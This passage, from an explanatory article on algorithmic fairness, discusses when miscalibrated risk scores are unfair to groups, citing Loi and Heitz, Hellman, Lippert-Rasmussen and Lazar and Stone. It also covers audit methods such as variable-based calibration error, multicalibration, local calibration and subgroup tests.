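Groups A and B can replace Ann and Bob if the outcome is enjoying a film. The table gives the average benefit per film offered.

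| | Alternative worth 0 | Alternative worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| B, original scores | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| B, corrected scores | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| B, no scores | 0 | 0.50 |

When the alternative is worth 0, B gets a third of A's benefit because the model can't predict the tastes of B's members as well, and correcting the scores doesn't help. When the alternative is worth 0.5, overconfidence makes B worse off by 0.15 per film, and people in B would do better to ignore the scores. A group can therefore be worse off than another even with perfectly calibrated scores, and we can't tell how much of the gap is due to miscalibration by comparing the groups.

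Loi and Heitz add that equal error rates would not protect Bob. Suppose men and women make equally many mistakes, but the films men wrongly watch have a 10% chance of pleasing them and those women wrongly watch have a 40% chance. Each mistake then costs a man 0.8 and a woman 0.2. By a false positive, however, Loi and Heitz here mean a film with a chance below 50% that someone watches, whether or not they end up liking it. With the usual definition and an alternative worth 0, the average benefit is

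b × (1 − FNR) − (1 − b) × FPR,

where b is the share of films that the group would enjoy. If men and women have the same b and the same two error rates, they benefit equally. So equal error rates can protect Bob after all, but only at one cut-off and only if the base rates match. Viewers with better books will use other cut-offs, where the error rates may differ.

### The judge

In the second case, a judge decides whom to release on parole, using labels of high and low risk. The labels come from calibrated scores, with different cut-offs for men and women to make both error rates equal across the sexes. Because the base rates differ, the labels cannot also imply the same chances of reoffending for both sexes. Loi and Heitz count a harm of 1 for each person who stays in prison but would not have reoffended, and 0 for everyone else. The average harm to people who would not reoffend is the false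 positive rate, which is the same for men and women. Neither sex is worse off, so the fifth condition fails and the miscalibrated labels are not discriminatory.

The result depends heavily on that measure of harm. In the earlier example of equal error rates, with base rates of 50% in A and 32% in C, the court flagged 338 of the 1,000 people in A and 265 of the 1,000 in C.

| Measure of harm | A | C |
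|---|---|---|
| Needless detentions, as a share of people who would not reoffend | 13.5% | 13.5% |
| Needless detentions, as a share of everyone | 6.8% | 9.2% |
| All detentions, as a share of everyone | 33.8% | 26.5% |

The groups are equally well off by the first measure, which Loi and Heitz use. C is worse off by the second, because more of its members would not reoffend and so risk being detained needlessly. A is worse off by the third, which assumes that prison also harms people who would have reoffended. Loi and Heitz describe their measure as reasonable and simple, and they accept that another measure might require a different criterion of fairness. But whether "many acts of this type make the group worse off" seems to depend on an average over the whole group, as in the second or third row.

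The judge's case also offers only limited support for miscalibrated probabilities, because the scores behind the labels are calibrated. The labels differ in meaning only because someone set the cut-offs that way. Loi and Heitz reply that the labels are what affect the defendants. That is true, but group B's probabilities are themselves miscalibrated, and a judge who reads 0.8 as an 80% risk does not know that anything needs adjusting.

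*Fair equality of chances* applies one principle to both cases: people who are equal in the relevant respect should have the same expected benefit, whatever their group. In the judge's case, the relevant respect is whether someone will reoffend and the benefit is release, which leads to error-rate balance. In Ann and Bob's case, the relevant respect is the decision they make based on a score and the benefit is enjoying the film, which leads to same-score parity.

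### Which way the harm runs

Overprediction raises a group's scores, which makes detention more likely if the score measures risk and extra care more likely if it measures illness. Overconfidence makes high scores too high and low scores too low, so its effect also depends on the cut-off. The table compares group B's original scores of 0.8 and 0.2 with the corrected scores of 0.6 and 0.4.

| A high score leads to | Cut-off of 0.7 | Cut-off of 0.3 |
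|---|---|---|
| Detention | The court detains 500 more people, 200 of whom would not reoffend | The court releases 500 more people, 200 of whom reoffend |
| Extra care | The hospital treats 500 more people, 300 of whom are ill | The hospital turns away 500 more people, 200 of whom are ill |

The same scores harm B in a court with a high cut-off and in a hospital with a low one. With the cut-offs reversed, many people in B benefit from the error, but it may harm others, such as the victims of new crimes or patients who lose a place to someone less ill.

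Changing what happens to people with high scores can therefore reduce the harm without changing the scores. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson has proposed that courts respond to high risk with support instead of detention. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Deborah Hellman agrees that unequal false positive rates would then matter less, but she expects practical and political obstacles.

Overconfidence can also harm a group by keeping its cases from human review, whether a high score is a burden or a benefit. Suppose an organization lets the model decide when its confidence is at least 75% and sends all other cases to a person. The model's confidence is 80% for everyone in A and B, so nobody gets a review. Correcting the scores would lower its confidence in B to 60% and send all 1,000 of B's cases to a reviewer. Without the correction, the model makes 400 unchecked mistakes in B, compared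 with 200 in A. A review may be slow or intrusive, and the reviewer may do no better than the model, but people in B lose a safeguard that the organization meant them to have.

### Belief, action and the balance of errors

Hellman thinks we shouldn't look for unfairness in calibration, because calibration bears on what to believe about a person and fairness usually concerns how to treat them. In one of her examples, a mother finds a bat in the house where her baby sleeps. The doctor thinks it very unlikely that the baby has rabies but recommends the injections anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror is 75% sure that John punched Bill. She should acquit John in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one, where the standard of proof is lower. The right decision depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be as well as on the evidence.

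Loi and Heitz disagree that calibration is mainly a matter of belief, and Bob's case supports them, since he acts badly because he believes the wrong number. The juror would also act badly if she thought it 75% likely that John threw the punch when the evidence made it only 40% likely. The doctor can be wrong about the exact risk of rabies and still act well only because every plausible figure justifies the injections. Hellman grants that accurate beliefs often matter for decisions and that a less accurate test for one group could be unfair, but she thinks whether it is unfair depends on how the test goes wrong.

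Hellman imagines an exam that measures men's knowledge less accurately than women's. If the errors give some badly prepared men good grades, well-prepared men can no longer stand out from them, and neither can well-prepared women if whoever reads the grades doesn't know a student's sex. She concludes that the exam may be unfair to good students but not to men compared with women. Her reasoning doesn't extend to an exam that gives men lower grades than they deserve.

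Hellman proposes comparing the ratio of false positive to false negative rates as a better sign of unfair treatment. For COMPAS, the ratio was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. Hellman warns that it would be misleading to infer that the court thought it worse to release a dangerous Black person than a dangerous white one, since the ratio also depends on base rates. She treats a difference as a reason to check whether the data are biased and whether the score compounds an earlier injustice. For instance, a parole board compounds an injustice if it holds childhood abuse against a prisoner because abused people reoffend more often, since the prisoner then suffers again for what someone else did.

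In *Algorithmic fairness and resentment*, Babic and Johnson King (2025) reach a similar test from a different starting point. They argue that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people from each group, not on the groups' outcomes. They draw on P. F. Strawson's idea that resentment is a response to a lack of goodwill, and on the economist Gary Becker's work on discrimination in the labour market. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they treat a difference in the ratio of false positives to false negatives as evidence, though not proof, that the decision-maker cares less about one group.

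Group B passes both tests. At a cut-off of 0.5 or 0.7, each group's false positive rate equals its false negative rate, so the ratio is 1 in both groups. B can even do worse on the tests once its overconfident scores are corrected. With corrected scores and a cut-off of 0.7, the court detains nobody in B. The false positive rate is then 0% and the false negative rate 100%, so B's ratio no longer matches A's, although the court is now applying its own standard correctly. The ratio can also differ when a court treats two groups with equal care. A and C both had calibrated scores and a cut-off of 0.5, but A had 100 false positives and 100 false negatives, while C had 40 and 160.

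The idea of equal care may still apply to B in another way. A developer who tested the model thoroughly on A and barely on B may have cared less about B, and people in B could reasonably resent that. A developer who tried equally hard for both groups but found too few records for B has not shown the same indifference. The error counts would be identical in both cases, so evidence about care would have to come from what the developer did.

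Scholars also disagree about whose gains can make up for the harm. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that a fair assessment of a crime prediction tool should count its effects on a whole racial minority, including people who might otherwise become victims of crime. Hellman replies that benefits to other people can't make the tool fair to those it scores. If an exam gives many well-prepared men bad grades, unprepared men who never took it may face less competition for jobs, but that doesn't make the exam fair to the men with bad grades. Much the same could be said within group B, where being too lenient with one person doesn't make the needless detention of another less harmful.

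### A hiring committee with equal error rates

Lippert-Rasmussen, whose definition Loi and Heitz use, has since argued that people don't normally regard a lack of calibration as unfair. Lippert-Rasmussen (2024), in *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, asks why an algorithm should have to meet a standard that nobody applies to a hiring committee. A related chapter, *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, gives the example of a committee that assesses 500 men and 500 women for a job. 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women, because past sexism kept women from gaining experience. The committee correctly judges 90% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified applicants, among both men and women.

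| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 180 | 20 |
| Judged qualified | 194 | 66 |
| Qualified, among those judged qualified | 84% | 27% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |

The hiring committee's verdict of "qualified" means something very different for men than for women. Yet researchers who tested the committee with identical applications under male and female names would find no bias, and most people would accept that result. Lippert-Rasmussen concludes that three claims cannot all be true: that a lack of calibration is not unfair in hiring, that it is unfair in sentencing, and that hiring and sentencing don't differ in this respect.

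He defends the first claim by imagining that the committee gives every man extra points. A man judged qualified could still be more likely to be qualified than a woman with the same verdict. If calibration were necessary for fairness, men could then complain of bias against them even though they receive extra points for being men. To defend the third claim, he argues that several possible differences between the settings don't matter. The use of software can't matter, because a committee and a computer that reached the same verdict on every applicant would be equally fair. Nor does it matter that prison is a harm and a job is a benefit, since one could equally describe release as a benefit. That leaves the claim about sentencing as the one to give up.

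He also uses Long's argument about false positive rates against calibration. Of the people the committee judges qualified, a larger share of the women than of the men are actually unqualified. An unqualified man who complained about this difference would have no reason to wish he were an unqualified woman, because his chance of being wrongly approved would still be 10%.

The comparison is less convincing for probabilities than for verdicts. The committee resembles a medical test that detects a disease equally well in two populations. A positive result is more often wrong where the disease is rarer, and doctors allow for this by combining the result with the base rate. A probability should already include the base rate, so someone who receives a score of 0.8 has no reason to adjust it further. The committee's verdicts could be fair and still be a poor basis for telling an employer that each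 approved applicant has an 84% chance of being qualified.

Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that a lack of calibration is unfair in sentencing unless it reflects a difference in base rates. He adds that if men and women were equally qualified on average, a lack of calibration might strongly suggest that the assessments were sexist. A and B have equal base rates, so his exception does not cover B, and B's scores would be unfair under his revised principle if a court used them in sentencing.

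### Equal chances for people with the same real risk

Defenders of error-rate balance can appeal to criminal trials, where it seems unfair for some innocent defendants to run a greater risk of conviction than others. Hedden's coin example challenges this argument because its predictor is faultless but has unequal error rates. One reply is to define errors by risk instead of outcome. On this definition, a court wrongly detains someone if their real risk at the time was below its cut-off, whatever they went on to do. Hedden's predictor then makes no errors in either room, because each coin's label gives its real chance of landing heads.

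With this definition, equalized odds gives a plausible result for group B. Suppose everyone in B with a score of 0.8 has a real risk of 60%, and everyone with a score of 0.2 has a real risk of 40%. At a cut-off of 0.5, the court sorts everyone in A and B correctly, so the higher error rates in B's records are not unfair. At 0.7, nobody in B should be detained, but the court detains half the group, while in A it detains only people whose real risk is above the cut-off. The revised criterion therefore counts the overconfidence as unfair exactly when it leads the court to detain people whose real risk is below its own cut-off.

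Nobody can observe a person's real risk. The 500 people in B with a score of 0.8 might each have a risk of 60%, or 300 of them might have been certain to reoffend and 200 certain not to. The court records would look the same in both cases. Supporters of the revised criterion accept that a procedure can be unfair in ways its operators cannot detect. They also have a reason to expect such unfairness to fall on marginalized groups, since having few job opportunities, for example, may raise a person's risk score even if that person would never commit a crime. But a criterion that depends on unobservable risks can explain why a score is unfair without giving an auditor a way to detect the unfairness.

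### Worse performance that someone could have avoided

In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Seth Lazar and Jake Stone (2023) argue that a model can be unjust even before anyone acts on it. They hold that a model is just only if no one can improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. They see this standard as a way to counter a pattern in which sensors, censuses and medical research work better for people who are already better off. For instance, exam monitoring software may work less well for students with darker skin, partly because camera makers treated lighter skin as normal.

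The injustice is more serious when the model performs worse because of past injustice than when the cause is an innocent statistical one. It also matters who endorses the model, since a state or a large technology company has more power to sustain injustice than a small contractor. Lazar and Stone find no injustice in Hedden's coin example, because the difference between the rooms has an innocent explanation and the rooms have no history of oppression. They think the game would start to seem unfair if it were repeated with real benefits and burdens, but Hedden denies this.

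If B is a disadvantaged group, its overconfident scores are a clear case of predictive injustice. The developer could correct them without making A worse off, and would need only enough records from B and permission to use group membership. B's high error rates are also unjust on this view if better data would reduce them at a reasonable cost, but perhaps not if B's outcomes are simply less predictable. If B is an advantaged group, the principle does not protect it.

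This account explains well why the same calibration gap can be a serious wrong in one model and a minor defect in another. It leaves open how large a loss to the advantaged group would be disproportionate. It also depends on the choice of performance measure, since at a cut-off of 0.5 the correction improves B's calibration but improves no decisions. Lazar and Stone recommend testing models over a range of reasonable cut-offs, which would reveal the benefit at 0.7. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) argues that predictive justice, like its rivals, cannot fully explain why two algorithms seem morally different even though both track crime patterns and both spread their harms unevenly between groups in an unjust society.

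### How a calibrated score can still do harm

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel showed in 2018 that a lender could discriminate on purpose and still have calibrated scores. In their example, the lender bases its scores on neighbourhood alone and ignores income and credit history. This resembles redlining, in which American banks refused loans to people in certain, often Black, neighbourhoods.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for loans from a mostly Black neighbourhood. Half have good credit and a 5% risk of default, and the other half have a 35% risk. The lender gives all of them a score of 20% and rejects everyone above 15%. The score is calibrated, because 200 of the 1,000 would default. If Black and white residents of each neighbourhood default at the same rate, the scores are also calibrated for each race. But the lender refuses loans to 500 people with good credit, 475 of whom would have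 repaid.

Recalibration cannot help these applicants, because all 1,000 have the same score, which already matches their default rate. They need a lender that uses the information it has. Several of the theories above can explain what is wrong. The lender leaves the neighbourhood's residents worse off, and if it ignores their credit histories because most residents are Black, it discriminates by Loi and Heitz's definition. Lazar and Stone would object that the lender could easily have avoided the poor performance.

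A careless correction could do something similar to group B. Giving everyone in B a score of 0.5 would remove the overconfidence, since half of them have the outcome, but it would also give the people at 60% the same score as those at 40%. In the film example with an alternative worth 0, B's average benefit would fall from 0.10 with the overconfident scores to 0 with the calibrated ones.

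## Checking calibration feature by feature

An auditor has to find a calibration gap before judging whether it is unfair, and overall figures such as the ECE can hide it completely. Suppose a model predicts whether patients have a disease and is 75% confident in every prediction. It is right about all of the young patients, who make up half of the total, but only half of the old patients, who make up the rest. Its overall accuracy is 75%, the same as its confidence, so its ECE is zero.

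| | Confidence | Accuracy | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 75% | 100% | 25 points underconfident |
| Old | 75% | 50% | 25 points overconfident |
| Everyone | 75% | 75% | 0 |

All the predictions fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the ECE is 0. Yet the model is only 50% accurate for old patients, which is no better than chance. An auditor who grouped the patients by age instead of confidence would find a calibration error of 25 points in each group.

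*On the Richness of Calibration* (Höltgen and Williamson, 2023) traces the habit of grouping predictions by the model's output partly to weather forecasting. Early evaluators had the forecasts and the weather that followed, but not the information behind the forecasts, so they could only group days by forecast. People who audit a model today usually have its input data too.

### Variable-based calibration error

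Kelly and Smyth (2023), in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, measure calibration against one feature at a time. If V is the feature, such as age, the variable-based calibration error at a value v is

VCE(v) = |P(prediction is right | V = v) − E(confidence | V = v)|.

The VECE is the average of VCE(v) over the population. If it is zero, the model's average confidence matches its accuracy at every value of V, which is called feature-conditional calibration for V. To estimate the VECE, an auditor can sort people into, say, ten age bands and apply the ECE formula to those bands. The feature V can be one of the model's inputs, a fact the model never received, or something computed from the inputs, such as the length of a text.

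Like any average, the VECE does not show where the errors are. In the first example, with group membership as the feature, the VECE is 10 points, the same as the pooled ECE, although all of the error is in group B. Kelly and Smyth therefore plot the actual error rate and the predicted error rate (1 minus the confidence) against the feature. They draw both curves with LOESS, a smoothing method that estimates each point on a curve mainly from data with similar feature values, and add 95% confidence bands. The model is overconfident wherever the actual error rate is higher than the predicted one.

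They first apply this to a neural network that predicts cardiovascular disease. They had already recalibrated the network with Platt scaling, a standard method that maps old scores to new ones with a fitted logistic curve. On 15,000 test patients, the ECE was only 0.74%, but the VECE for age was 2.04%. The model was underconfident by five points or more for some younger patients and overconfident for older ones.

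### How far the two measures can differ

Kelly and Smyth prove that a model choosing among K possible answers can have an ECE of 0 and a VECE of

1/2 − 1/(2K).

In the proof, the model's confidence is always close to the midpoint between 1/K and 1, where K is the number of possible answers. Its accuracy is close to 100% for half of the population and close to 1/K, the accuracy of a random guess, for the other half. The gap between confidence and accuracy in each half is therefore close to 25 percentage points for a yes-or-no prediction and approaches 50 points as K grows. The example of young and old patients is the simplest version, with K = 2.

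With two answers, the gap can be larger than 25 points, although the theorem is about how large it can be. Suppose 51% of patients are young, and all the young patients are ill but none of the old ones are. A model that gives every patient a 51% chance of illness has 51% confidence and 51% accuracy, so its ECE is 0. Its VECE for age is almost 50 points, because it is right about all the young patients and wrong about all the old ones.

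A model can also have a VECE of 0 and a high ECE, so an auditor needs both measures. Suppose that, for patients of every age, a model has 50% confidence in half of its predictions and 100% in the rest, and is right 75% of the time in both halves. Average confidence and accuracy are both 75% at every age, so the VECE is 0, but the ECE is 25 points.

The two measures agree when a model is overconfident at every level of confidence and at every value of the feature. The absolute values in the formulas then make no difference, and each measure reduces to average confidence minus overall accuracy. Many neural networks are overconfident in this way before recalibration, so the two measures may start to differ only afterwards.

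This happened with a network that Kelly and Smyth trained on Adult Income, a dataset of American census records from 1994. The network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

| | Before recalibration | Platt scaling | Scaling-binning | Beta calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 20.67% | 4.57% | 2.27% | 1.65% |
| VECE for age | 20.67% | 10.13% | 9.25% | 9.59% |

The original network was almost 100% confident at every age but right only 79% of the time, and it made the most mistakes about people around 50. Each method in the table replaces a score with a new one that depends only on the old score. Since confidence hardly varied with age, the methods could barely distinguish between ages. Beta calibration, which is similar to Platt scaling but more flexible, lowered confidence by a similar amount at all ages. This left the network overconfident for people aged 35 to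 65 and made it underconfident for everyone else. At the worst age, the error was about 23 points.

Adult Income is the most extreme of the study's four datasets. For a language model that judged whether restaurant and shop reviews were positive, beta calibration cut the VECE for review length from 1.93% to 0.37%. For a model of bank customers, Platt scaling cut the VECE for age from 4.69% to 2.83%. Standard recalibration can therefore reduce feature-level calibration error, but a low ECE afterwards does not guarantee that it has.

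### Using the measure in a fairness audit

Kelly and Smyth recommend their method partly for fairness, because checks by group usually require someone to choose the groups beforehand. Age, for example, has no natural dividing lines. If an auditor of the Adult Income network compared people under 50 with people over 50, both groups would contain some people for whom the network is overconfident and some for whom it is underconfident, and much of the error could cancel out. A curve over all ages avoids this problem.

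The VECE can also rank features for closer inspection. After beta calibration, it was 9.95% for years of education, 9.59% for age and 7.94% for weekly working hours. It was 5.06% for the remaining numeric feature, census weight, which is the number of people in the population that a record represents. A high VECE is a reason to examine a feature but not by itself a sign of unfairness, because some features, such as census weight, don't define social groups.

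Errors can still cancel at a single value of the feature, partly because the VECE compares confidence with accuracy and does not measure whether scores are too high or too low. An auditor could instead compare the average score with the base rate at each value, but this would not detect overconfidence like group B's.

Höltgen and Williamson give an extreme example of how errors can cancel when scores are averaged. In every group, half the people have the outcome. A model gives a score of 0 to everyone who has it and 1 to everyone who does not. Every prediction is as wrong as possible, yet the average score matches the base rate in every group.

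They also object to using absolute values when the concern is fairness. If a risk score is 10 points too high for one group and 10 points too low for another, the absolute errors are equal, but the first group may face needless detention while the second benefits. They propose measuring how much the signed errors vary between groups. This measure is zero whenever every group has the same signed error, even a large one. For average scores, having the same signed error in every group amounts to Eva's base rate tracking.

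Checking one feature at a time can also miss errors in combinations of features. Suppose a model is 75% confident about everyone and is always right about young men and old women, but right only half the time about young women and old men. If the four groups are equally large, the VECE is 0 for age and 0 for sex, even though the model's confidence is off by 25 points in every group. The formulas work for combinations too, but ten features with five values each have almost ten million combinations, and most of them would contain nobody. Nor can these checks find a gap along a feature that the data do not record, such as a disability that patients never reported.

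### Multicalibration

Multicalibration handles combinations by requiring approximate calibration in a large collection of overlapping groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced it with the example of a bank whose algorithm gives everyone in a poor community the same low chance of repaying a mortgage. If that chance is the community's average, the score is calibrated for the community but too low for its creditworthy members, who lose out. The bank resembles the redlining lender in the previous section. If its data can distinguish the creditworthy members, multicalibration requires the score to be accurate for them too.

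Let C be a collection of groups, each containing at least a share γ of the population. A score is α-multicalibrated for C if, for every group g in C and every score r,

|P(Y = 1 | S = r, G = g) − r| ≤ α,

where G = g now means that a person belongs to g, and people can belong to many groups at once. The full definition makes an exception for a small part of each group, because some scores are too rare to check. The collection might include every group that four yes-or-no features can describe, such as unemployed women under 40 with diabetes. With 30 features to choose from, there are 438,480 such descriptions.

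Hébert-Johnson and colleagues restrict the collection to groups that an efficient computation can identify from the data. This restriction excludes groups that an auditor could identify only after seeing the outcomes, such as those in Hu's argument that every imperfect model is miscalibrated for some group. It also limits how far multicalibration can solve the reference class problem.

Their algorithm works as follows.

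1. Start with any set of scores, rounded so that many people share each value.
2. For each group and each score, use labelled data to estimate how many of the people in that group with that score have the outcome.
3. If the estimate differs from the score by more than the tolerance α, move all those people's scores by the difference.
4. Repeat until no group fails at any score.

Because the groups overlap, correcting one can create an error in another, but the process still ends because each correction brings the scores closer to the true probabilities overall. If the corrected people make up a share m of the population and their average error was d, the correction lowers the mean squared error by m × d². The mean squared error cannot fall below zero, which limits the number of corrections.

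In Hu's example of the 80% score, a correction by sex left small errors by race and larger ones for Black people aged 35. If the collection contains men, women and the groups defined by race and by age, and the tolerance is 5 points, the algorithm makes the same correction. The changes for men and for women each lower the mean squared error by 0.5 × 0.125², or about 0.008. The algorithm then stops because the remaining gaps of 2.5 points by race and by age are within the tolerance. It would correct the scores of Black people aged 35 only if the collection also included combinations of race and age.

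The method needs a lot of data, although the number of groups matters less than one might expect. The amount that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove to be sufficient grows in proportion to

log|C| / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5),

apart from constants, where |C| is the number of groups. Squaring the number of groups therefore only doubles the requirement, but halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. The groups and scores that the algorithm checks depend on its earlier corrections, so it could end up fitting accidents in the sample. To prevent this, it adds random noise to its estimates, a technique from research on data privacy.

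Running time grows linearly with the number of groups. According to *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026), researchers commonly evaluate a fixed list of interpretable groups instead of searching an abstract collection.

Multicalibration offers little protection if the data are poor. If a bank knows nothing about people in a poor community except that they live there, giving all of them the same score satisfies multicalibration. If it has lent to few of them, it may have too few records to find the creditworthy ones. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also point out that the true probabilities may reflect historical discrimination, for instance in salaries, and multicalibration would reproduce it.

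### Local calibration

Local calibration replaces a list of groups with a measure of how similar people are. Luo, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2021), in *Local Calibration*, calculate an error for each person x from people with similar features and similar confidence:

LCE(x) = |Σ k(x, x_i) × (confidence_i − correct_i)| / Σ k(x, x_i).

The sums cover everyone in the same confidence bin as x, and correct_i is 1 if the model is right about person i and 0 if it is wrong. The weight k(x, x_i) is close to 1 for people very similar to x and falls towards 0 as similarity decreases. A setting called the bandwidth determines how quickly. If the bandwidth is very large, everyone in the bin counts equally, so the result is the bin's ordinary calibration error. If it is very small, only x counts, which gives almost no information about calibration because a single prediction is either right or wrong.

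Luo and colleagues tested a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. In the confidence bin with the best overall calibration, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.6 percentage points, but the average local error was 4.1 points. The network was overconfident about some kinds of photograph and underconfident about others, so most of the error cancelled out in the overall figure. Some of the difference between the two figures may be due to chance, because each local error is averaged over fewer photographs and so varies more.

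They also tested whether local error could reveal problems in groups that the measure did not use. On four tasks, including predicting violent reoffending and neighbourhood crime rates, they compared the largest local error with the largest error in any group defined by race or, for celebrity photographs, by hair. Across repeated runs, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.80 with one way of measuring similarity, compared with between −0.20 and 0.10 for the ECE. This suggests that local error can reveal group problems even when the groups are not recorded. However, the local and group errors are both maximums over small sets of people, so chance errors in the same data could account for part of the correlation.

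The results depend on what counts as similar. For photographs, Luo and colleagues used the internal features of another neural network. Höltgen and Williamson point out that such features are opaque, which makes it harder to explain why a group defined by them matters ethically. A complaint about how a model treats people under 60 is easier to understand than one about how it treats photographs in a particular region of a network's feature space.

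### Tests for any miscalibrated subgroup

Finding every group with a calibration error takes far more data than finding out whether at least one exists. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, designed a test for whether at least one exists. The simplest version follows these steps to look for people whose risk the model underestimates.

1. Choose a tolerance δ, such as 2.5 percentage points, and add it to every score.
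2. Split the audit data in two. On the first part, train several models to predict the residual, Y − (S + δ), from people's features.
3. Rank the people in the second part by predicted residual, from highest to lowest.
4. Go down the ranking and keep a running total of each person's actual residual multiplied by their predicted one. Record the highest total that any of the models reaches.
5. Simulate new outcomes from the raised scores many times and repeat step 4 for each simulation. If the real total is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, conclude that the model underestimates the risk of some group by more than δ.

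If one of the models in step 2 has learned to identify an underestimated group, the group's members are near the top of the ranking. The running total rises steeply over these members, then levels off or falls. The position of the peak gives an idea of the group's size. A test that averaged over the whole population would dilute the signal from a small group.

Feng and colleagues applied a version of the test to a model that predicts death within a year, using records from a public hospital in San Francisco. They trained the model on 250,000 patients and audited it with samples of 4,000 to 8,000, repeating the process 40 times. The detection rate reached 100%, more than five times that of rival tests. They found little evidence that the model overestimated anyone's risk. Age and the original score contributed most to the result. The researchers then plotted calibration by age and found that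 the model underestimated risk for patients under 60 with scores above 40%. A plot of average error by age alone could have missed this error, because other patients under 60 would have dominated the average.

Vashistha and Farahi (2025), in *I-trustworthy Models*, test for local calibration by comparing pairs of people. Their statistic is

KLCE² = E[(Y − S) × (Y′ − S′) × k(S, S′) × l(X, X′)],

where Y, S and X are the outcome, score and features of one person, and Y′, S′ and X′ are those of another. The weights k and l are large when the two people have similar scores and similar features. If the model is locally calibrated, its errors for different people are unrelated, so the products average zero. If it is wrong in the same direction about similar people, the average is positive. Vashistha and Farahi simulate outcomes from a calibrated model to find out how large the statistic can be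 by chance.

A model trained on the COMPAS data failed a test of local calibration by age, sex and race. Four standard recalibration methods each reduced the error, but the model still failed after every one. Models of home ownership also failed for household income and race, even after recalibration for multicalibration. This doesn't refute the theory of multicalibration, which allows a small error and covers only a chosen collection of groups. A test with data on almost 50,000 households can detect small errors.

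A model with a larger calibration error can pass the test if the dataset is smaller. Vashistha and Farahi estimated a KLCE² of 0.0009 for a model trained on the Adult Income dataset, which has 32,561 records, and 0.0031 for a model trained on a heart disease dataset with 918 records. The first model failed decisively, while the second passed with a p-value of 0.26. The test also becomes less sensitive as the number of features grows, and its results depend on the choice of weights.

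### Chance errors in small groups

A small group can pass a test despite real errors, but chance also inflates its ECE, as the first section explained. Using more bins makes this worse. Suppose an auditor divides a group of 100 people into ten equal bins, and each prediction has about a 50% chance of being right. With only ten people in a bin, the share of right answers differs from 50% by about 12 points on average, so the group's ECE is about 12 points even if the model is perfectly calibrated for it. In a group of 10,000, each bin has 1,000 people and the ECE is about 1.3 points. An auditor who compared a minority of 100 with a majority of 10,000 could therefore report a gap of about 11 points when the model is perfectly calibrated for both groups.

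The VECE has the same bias. If Kelly and Smyth used ten bins for their cardiovascular model, as they did in their other experiments, a perfectly calibrated model would have shown an error of about 0.9 percentage points on the 15,000 test patients by chance. The reported ECE of 0.74% is below that, so it isn't evidence of miscalibration, but the VECE of 2.04% is more than twice the chance level.

Looking for the worst group makes the problem much more serious. In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) used census data on 134,094 Californian households to predict which owned a tablet computer. They generated up to 1,000 groups of at least ten members by repeatedly splitting the data on randomly chosen features. Recalibration clearly improved the predictions, yet the largest error in any group rose from 0.41 to 0.53. Those worst groups were so small that chance alone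 would have produced an error of about 0.2 in each.

The simplest remedy is to simulate outcomes from the model's scores, calculate each group's ECE many times, and compare the real ECE with the simulated ones. An auditor can also draw a random 100 people from the larger group, so that chance inflates both groups' ECEs equally. Using fewer bins also reduces the bias, but very wide bins let real errors cancel out. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives a number of bins that balances these two problems.

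Other remedies change the estimate itself. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) compares seven estimators on simulated data from perfectly calibrated models. Apart from one that did badly in realistic conditions, the least biased was a version of the ECE that corrects for chance error and puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin. *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ₂ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) uses squared errors instead of absolute ones. Its estimator multiplies the errors of different people in the same bin, so that chance errors average out, much as they do in the test by Vashistha and Farahi. The method in *V-ECE* (2026) learns a correction to the scores from some of the data, then measures how much it helps on the rest. A poor correction can only make the estimate too low, so this method is more likely to miss a real error in a small group than to produce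 a false one.

Guy and colleagues do without bins. They rank a group's members by score, add up outcome minus score along the ranking, and divide by the number of people. The difference between the highest and lowest values of this running total, known as the Kuiper statistic, is the largest total error over any range of scores. For a perfectly calibrated group with scores near 50%, it still averages up to about 8 points with 100 people and 0.8 points with 10,000. To compare groups, they therefore divide each group's statistic D_g by σ_g, the standard deviation that chance would give the group's average error:

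M = max over groups of D_g × σ_all / σ_g,

where σ_all is the same standard deviation for the whole population. On the Californian data, M fell from 0.057 to 0.017 after recalibration, which reflects the real improvement.

This weighting makes errors in small groups count for less. If a group makes up 1% of the population, its error must be about ten times as large as the error in the whole population to have the same effect on M. Guy and colleagues accept this because developers usually fix the largest problems first. In a fairness audit, however, a severe error in a small group might be the main concern, so an auditor could instead report each group's error with a confidence interval.

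The opposite mistake is to leave group size out of account when errors are averages over the whole population. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) describes a general form of multicalibration that combines a choice of group with a choice of scores. In simple cases, such checks come down to the largest value of

|E[c(X) × h(S) × (Y − S)]|,

where c(X) is 1 for members of the group and h(S) is 1 for the chosen scores, and both are 0 otherwise. A 20-point error in a group that makes up 2% of the population contributes only 0.4 points. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* therefore also reports the ECE of the worst group, calculated among its own members, but that figure is exposed to the chance errors described above.

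### What a failed check proves

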